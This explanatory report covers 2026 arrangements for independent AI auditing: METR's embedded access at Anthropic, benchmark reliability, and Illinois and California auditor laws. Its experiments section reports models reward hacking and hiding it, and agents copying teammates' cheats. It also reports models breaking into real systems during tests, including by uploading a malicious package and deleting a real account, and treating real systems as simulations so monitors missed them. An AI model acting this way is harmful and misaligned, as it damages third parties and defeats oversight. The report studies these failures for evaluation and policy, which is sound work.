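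The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not the safety of the company. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor, while an AAL-1 audit might find nothing wrong at a company that is hiding a serious problem.

### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessors. They also have company computers and office space.

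Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluation as a way to be accountable without publishing everything. Some information about its safety work could help malicious users, and some, such as details of training, is commercially valuable. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does and to publish their conclusions. It says evaluators must be expert and independent, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

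Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic's loss of the veto was a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed. But when a company has a veto, readers can't know how many other reviews it has blocked, and assessors may write more cautiously.

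| METR assessment in 2026 | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning and written answers from OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | The model for 10 business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the result |
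| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (October) | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Speed of Anthropic's AI research (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had |

Anthropic compared the METR team to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large American banks to supervise them. The two groups have similar daily access but different powers. A bank can't end its examiners' visits, and regulators can order it to change its practices. METR can't make Anthropic respond to its conclusions, but it can publish them, whereas bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

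### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreements, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire develop methods for understanding what happens inside AI models. Each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

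A company would find it harder to influence four assessors than one, and the four are likely to notice different problems. But if each looks only at its agreed subject, a risk that falls between those subjects may get no attention. Delays can also matter a great deal, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the company has released it.

### METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic

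METR's most detailed published assessment of a single company so far examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because AI systems that help build their successors could improve faster than people can develop safeguards for them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of work for one person. They interviewed Anthropic's employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

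METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

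When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The public evidence therefore shows fairly clearly that progress had sped up, but it is quite uncertain by how much.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this estimate substantially uncertain too. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

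The access proved most useful for comparing the public and private versions of the same document. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

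The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters here because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, and the company itself judges whether its models have crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

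Even with months of access, METR could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own acceleration threshold. Unlike the immersion requirement for hair dryers, that threshold depends on a quantity that METR could only estimate at between about 1.3 and 3. The standard needs either a more precise measurement or a rule for handling unclear results.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers of the November report can check only part of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

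Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because a competitor could learn a lot from how Anthropic divides its computing power between different kinds of training, and AI development might speed up further if rivals copied its methods. But the redactions cover most of the strongest evidence, so it is hard to call them narrow.

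METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This safeguard is valuable because readers at least know that something is missing.

The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. This makes the redactions a more serious limitation, because outside experts might have interpreted the same data differently.

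Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but thought Congress should demand the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more routine solution: the public gets a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators get the complete one. A regulator could then check whether the evidence supports the published conclusions, without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

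### How far practice has moved since January

The November assessment went beyond AAL-1 in its access to internal data and employees. It was less clearly an AAL-2 audit, which should cover risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. METR's report examined only the speed of research, which bears on several of these risks, and did not cover any of the four in full.

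METR also worked largely with data that Anthropic provided. Its staff probably had a better chance than earlier assessors of noticing omissions, since they could use internal systems and question employees. But nobody has shown that an assessor could detect determined deception, so AAL-3 and AAL-4 still seem out of reach.

AI audits go out of date because models change rapidly. An assessor who visits for 10 days to test a model knows little about next month's version, but one embedded at the company can follow changes as they happen.

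### Keeping secrets safe

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an assessor who works with several of them is an attractive target for thieves. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks, including model theft, accidental data exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. They rate how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from sending questions to a model to examining its internal workings or training data. They also match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual protections, and say whether the developer, the assessor or both should provide them.

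The project drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google funded it, which may explain its close attention to developers' security concerns. But common rules could also help assessors, because a company would find it harder to refuse, on security grounds, access that its competitors allow.

One principle Hurel and colleagues recommend is "least privilege", which means giving people only the access they need for a task. This works well for a defined test but badly for finding unexpected problems. An assessor who can open only the files relevant to an agreed question won't come across an alarming result in another folder.

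METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). METR also reported two attacks on its systems in 2026. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

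### Who pays

METR depends on donations, though a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. In August 2026, it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has never accepted money from an AI company, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. This avoids the problem seen in Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors.

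METR does accept free use of the companies' models. For example, OpenAI paid for about $400,000 of model usage when METR investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR describes the inquiry as a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate.

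That sum is small next to $71 million, and METR could probably replace it with donations, but money could not replace access to unreleased models and internal records. Even an assessor that is funded by donors and can do without a client's fees has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, because without access it would have much less to publish. Like Strausz's certifier, METR has a reputation to protect, but that reputation depends partly on access that the companies can withdraw.

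Donors may create a different bias. Many who fund research on catastrophic AI risks are presumably already worried about them, so an assessor might feel pressure to produce alarming results. The November report does not fit that suspicion particularly well, since METR stressed its uncertainty and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low.

Personal ties also connect assessors to AI companies. They are harder to avoid than financial ties because few people understand frontier AI well enough to assess it, and many of them know each other. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center and separated from it in 2023. In 2022, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center. One of the foundation's chief executives, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. These ties don't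 show that anyone influenced METR's findings. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose those that remain.

### Employees who talk to assessors

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke rules on handling sensitive information.

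The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was Korbak's way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

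Outsiders can't tell from the public accounts what information the researchers shared or whether OpenAI had authorized them to share it, so they can't judge who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from an assessor it has invited. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could lead other employees who aren't sure what they may tell METR to say less. Clear written rules about what employees can discuss with assessors would protect both sides.

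OpenAI kept working with METR after the announcement. METR published its study of OpenAI's monitoring systems less than two weeks later, and OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor the following month.

### Whether METR is a meaningful check

In September 2026, the writer SE Gyges argued that METR is not a meaningful check on AI companies. METR describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence so that others can make informed decisions, and it has said in the past that it did not claim to have audited anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. Anthropic claims more for METR's work, citing it as a way to make Anthropic's decisions publicly accountable.

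Gyges's charge is easiest to defend if a "check" means the power to stop something. METR cannot block a release, fine a company or make it hand over documents. Companies choose whether to invite METR and can decline to renew the arrangement. When Gyges made the charge, Anthropic could still veto at least some of METR's reviews.

METR has nevertheless published conclusions unfavorable to its hosts. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the question wording and the assumption that people answer such surveys accurately. In November, METR disputed Anthropic's account of how close the company was to its own threshold.

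Commercial pressure does not always discourage the publication of worrying findings. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's November report came out. The finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast worried people concerned about safety, but investors might welcome it. A harder test of the arrangement would be a finding that gave Anthropic a reason to delay a profitable model, and METR has not yet published one under the new terms.

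## Experiments: how reliable the tests used on AI are

Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks to METR for the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Such scores help an assessor only if the tests are sound. A product laboratory would want to know whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, whether another tester would get the same result, and whether the result applies to the product people use. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly answer these questions for AI, and most of the answers are discouraging.

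### What benchmarks measure

UL's engineers turned a light switch on and off 6,000 times to measure the wear that would ruin it in a house. AI researchers often want to measure something vaguer, such as reasoning or harmlessness, so they choose questions or tasks to stand in for it. Such a benchmark is valid if a high score is good evidence of that quality.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched more than 46,000 conference papers and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models. Almost all had at least one weakness. About 78 percent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest may be unable to tell whether one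 model scored higher than another by chance.

Reusing existing questions can also distort a score. About 38 percent of the benchmarks took questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which a model may have seen in training. And a mathematics contest that bans calculators uses easy numbers, so a high score on it doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review is limited because two experts who examined the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and because only about 8 percent of the benchmarks concerned alignment, meaning whether AI systems act as people intend. But Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks often rest on contested definitions, so there is little reason to expect safety tests to be more valid than the rest.

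AI developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test, deliberately or not. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### Models that cheat on tests

A model can sometimes pass a test's automatic checks while violating the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

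Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). UK AISI used another AI model to search the records of each run for forbidden actions, and checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had found. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

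Human inspectors can miss cheating too. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes how to avoid both problems by planting loopholes in the tasks and having a program detect when an agent uses them. This should give a dependable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

### Whether two testers get the same result

Government AI institutes from several countries have been testing models together since November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first trial, which is described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The third and largest exercise had nine participants, including Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. It mainly aimed to improve methods for testing AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

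In the cybersecurity part, British, Australian and EU testers first ran two models on the same two public benchmarks with the same settings. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. The testers then changed the settings.

| What testers changed or examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Temperature, a setting for how random the output is | One model became less accurate as it rose; the other hardly changed |
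| Token limit, doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| A single tool or a single prompt | No significant effect on overall success |
| Faults in the virtual computers used for the tests | Models met them on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed |

The results for tools, prompts and token limits are mildly reassuring. But the testers tested only two models, with few variations and limited statistical power, so they could have missed real differences. Earlier joint exercises found that small changes in method can make a large difference. The faults are more worrying because they could make a model look less capable than it is, although the affected tasks were still solvable.

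The other part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. People and two AI judges separately marked each response as a pass or a fail (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The AI judges disagreed with the people in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and were more lenient than the people for most languages.

Disagreement on that scale could decide whether a model passes. Suppose people would pass 40 of 100 responses and an AI judge disagrees with them on 23. If the judge is more lenient in all 23 cases, it passes 63 responses. If it is more lenient in about half of them and stricter in the rest, it passes about 40, and the overall rate looks right even though nearly a quarter of the individual verdicts differ.

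An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to operate its tools. The better of the two agents passed about 57 percent of tasks in its best language, but its responses to the rest were not necessarily dangerous. A certifier would have to separate harmful agents from incompetent or overcautious ones.

A product certifier would also want to compare verdicts from several laboratories that tested the same model without coordinating. The institutes deliberately matched their setups, which makes sense for studying methods but can't show how closely independent testers would agree.

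### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in retrieving a secret from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the real company's user data and deleted an account.

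Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this description, saying it had relied too much on a model's stated beliefs. In further experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the record with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever allowed it to continue.

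Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted targets.

The company was assessing its own models, and it has an interest in presenting the fault as one it can fix. But it published the full record of the worst incident, reported results that reflect badly on its newer models, and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. A separate test by UK AISI also makes it harder to blame the configuration error alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model still took unauthorized actions.

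### When a model recognizes a test

Anthropic then recreated the situation on a simulated internet and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

In every harmful run, the model treated some part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs, and therefore in at least 62 percent of all its runs. In the remaining harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors.

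This time the model was right that it was in a simulation, so the rates are hard to interpret. They may exaggerate the danger if the models would stop in a real system, but Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation, so they may be a fair warning. Anthropic adds that the AI auditor running the tests was trying to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates.

Some models are poor at telling real systems from test systems. When Anthropic showed nine models the records of two real break-ins and asked whether the systems were real, Mythos 5.1 answered yes about 65 percent of the time for one record and 79 percent for the other. Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered yes at most 22 percent of the time.

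A more familiar worry is that a model will recognize a test and behave better than usual. The incident records contain a hint of an effect in the opposite direction, where Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a tester can't correct for this by adjusting every score by a fixed amount.

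An AI's behavior in use can differ from its behavior in tests for reasons other than recognizing the test. Many tests involve one agent working alone, but companies also use teams of agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for a single agent would therefore be a poor guide to how a team of agents behaves.

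### What an update does to a result

Further training adjusts numbers that affect a model's behavior on many tasks at once, so testers can't identify a part of the model that the update didn't change and reuse its old test result. By contrast, someone who repaints a hair dryer's casing can be fairly sure that the circuit in the plug still works.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release. The first version's training included impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, and the second's left them out. The second version scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

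Small declines like that are hard to detect. If an update raised the share of runs in which a model cheats from 4 to 6 percent, a tester would need about 1,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold. After most updates, a developer would need to repeat only a fraction of the original test if it knew which behaviors the update affected, but it usually doesn't.

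The model is only part of what a customer buys. A developer or customer also writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and chooses the tools it can use. A model that can only suggest a bank transfer poses a different hazard once it has a tool that can make the transfer, even without retraining.

Instructions can have a large effect. Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's break-in with small additions to what the model had read and measured how often it took any action against the real company.

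| Addition to the record | Runs with action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the user forbidding access | 0% |

A developer could therefore pass this test by adding one sentence to the prompt, then sell the model without that sentence. Differences between the tested version and the one sold can also make a product look worse than it is. The models in the four incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get, and Anthropic found that those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

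UL required makers to consult it before altering a design, and European aviation regulators have so far accepted only models that stop learning before approval. An AI certificate would similarly have to name the model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards that the tester examined, and state which changes would void it. This would be difficult when customers write their own prompts and connect their own tools, because the developer may never see the final product.

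### Gray Swan's cheating scores

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines its reward hacking score as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

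| Model | Developer | Cheating score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer who needs a trustworthy agent has good reason to prefer the model at the top to the one at the bottom, because the difference is far too large to be luck. Results also can't carry over between versions, since Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

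If a regulator set a pass mark of 5 percent, Opus 5.5 would pass with 4.1 percent, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could easily be above the limit. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and more repeats would help only a little if the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between scenarios. In that case, reducing the margin of error to about one percentage point would take roughly 270 scenarios. Even a model that never cheated in 300 independent runs could have a true rate as high as 1 percent by the 3/n bound.

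An average can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, the same as an agent that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. Both would pass, but a company whose work resembled the one bad scenario would find the first agent useless.

The regulator would also have to decide how much each kind of cheating matters. Deleting a colleague's file is worse than fooling a scoring program, but a score based on the share of runs with cheating counts them equally. Nobody yet knows how much real damage a model that scores 5 percent does compared with one that scores 10 percent, so a pass mark for cheating would be a guess for now. For dryers, by contrast, CPSC could show that deaths fell after UL tightened its standard.

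Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the test harder for others to repeat. UL gave manufacturers its standard in advance, which did little harm because a dryer designed to survive immersion does survive it. An AI model trained on published cheating scenarios might learn to behave well only in those. One compromise would be to publish the rules and some examples, and let a second laboratory write and run its own private scenarios. If the two laboratories then ranked and scored models similarly, a pass mark would be much better supported.

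Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. If models had to reach a pass mark before companies could sell them, those private sales would create a conflict of interest.

### Monitors that look inside the model

Better evidence might come from a model's internal activity. An assessor who could interpret that activity reliably would not need to trust the model's behavior during tests or its explanations for that behavior.

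Those accounts can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its existing AI monitors on the record of Mythos 5's break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. But removing the reasoning would not always help. In another incident, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing.

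Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), team member Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is becoming practical. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

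The September assessment used similar tools, which gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state. Before a certifier could rely on these tools, someone would have to measure how often they are wrong. That is hard because nobody has an independent way to know what a model's internal activity means. For now, the tools are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out.

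### What a proof can certify

Mathematical proof can rule out certain failures completely, at least in ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first. Such work used to be slow, and experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

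One of the new results proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers every one of those inputs, which are too many to test, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply. Anyone can rerun the checking program and get the same answer, which makes a proof more repeatable than any of the AI tests above.

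The guarantee covers only the statement proved. This one does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or other kinds of errors. A proof also doesn't help with a property that users need if the statement leaves it out. If someone changes the code, they need a new proof, although a computer can check it quickly.

Proving that a language model is safe is much harder, because nobody has a precise definition of harmful behavior. But proofs could help certify the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that restricts its internet access. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A proof about the isolation software would have prevented them only if it also covered the testers' configuration.

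## Laws, standards and credentials for AI auditors

In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and California passed two laws about who may audit AI systems. None of these laws sets a pass mark for a model. Under the Illinois law, auditors mainly check whether a company keeps its own promises, which they can do even though tests of the models are still unreliable.

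### An audit against the company's own plan

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Each must also hire an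 independent auditor every year to check that it complies.

The framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the company chooses those thresholds. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while another promises only to "consider further safeguards". If both release equally dangerous models, the auditor must fault the first and may have to pass the second. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the law gives companies a reason to promise little. Publishing the frameworks weakens that incentive, because customers and journalists can compare them.

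The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Nobody approves auditors in advance, so the developer judges an auditor's competence when choosing one. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year.

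Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises. The law doesn't expressly mention interviews with employees or tests of the models, both of which METR relied on at Anthropic. Auditors might have to negotiate for these.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions there too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the evidence.

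Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For the smallest company covered, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. An unfavorable report doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, and the law sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

The law also starts an official loss record. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, and the emergency management agency will publish anonymized information about them every year from January 2029. But most kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materializes. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 injured nobody, so a developer probably wouldn't have to report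 similar ones. The record will therefore leave out many near misses, which engineers learn a great deal from.

### Registration in California

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors instead of developers. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This definition probably excludes tests of what a model can do.

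To register, an auditor must pay a fee and supply contact details, a description of its services in 500 words or fewer, and a list of the California laws it audits under. It must also list any certifications it holds and submit a written procedure that names the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The law requires no examination, degree or minimum experience. The people on an audit must collectively have the necessary skills, but the auditor decides whether they do unless someone complains.

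California's AI auditors will initially have to prove less than Wyoming's first engineers, who had to pass a scored examination in 1907. Registration is like a license in that practicing without it is illegal, but it is weak evidence of competence because it shows little more than that a firm completed the paperwork. The state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The law lets the state adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, so it could require more later.

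The registry still has some uses. People can report misconduct through it, and the state can investigate and remove an auditor. The independence rules are also more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a system or process that it materially designed, built or operated for the client;
- assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months;
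- let anyone working on the audit seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators shortened the ban to the duration of the audit, so an auditor could give a company a favorable report and apply for a job there right afterward.

Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience of professional discipline, which AI evaluators lack. But an accountant's license is not evidence that its holder understands language models.

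### Designation in California

A second California law, SB 813, creates a more selective status. By January 1, 2028, the state must publish criteria for designating some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must submit evidence of their qualifications, and the state must consider their technical staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the amount doesn't depend on the result.

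This is much closer to accreditation than AB 1405 is. But each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could both follow the rules, test the same model differently and reach different conclusions.

No company has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). Fathom, which sponsored the bill, describes a more ambitious plan in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set standards for outcomes, licensed organizations would compete to check whether AI systems met them, and developers would volunteer to be checked in return for a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

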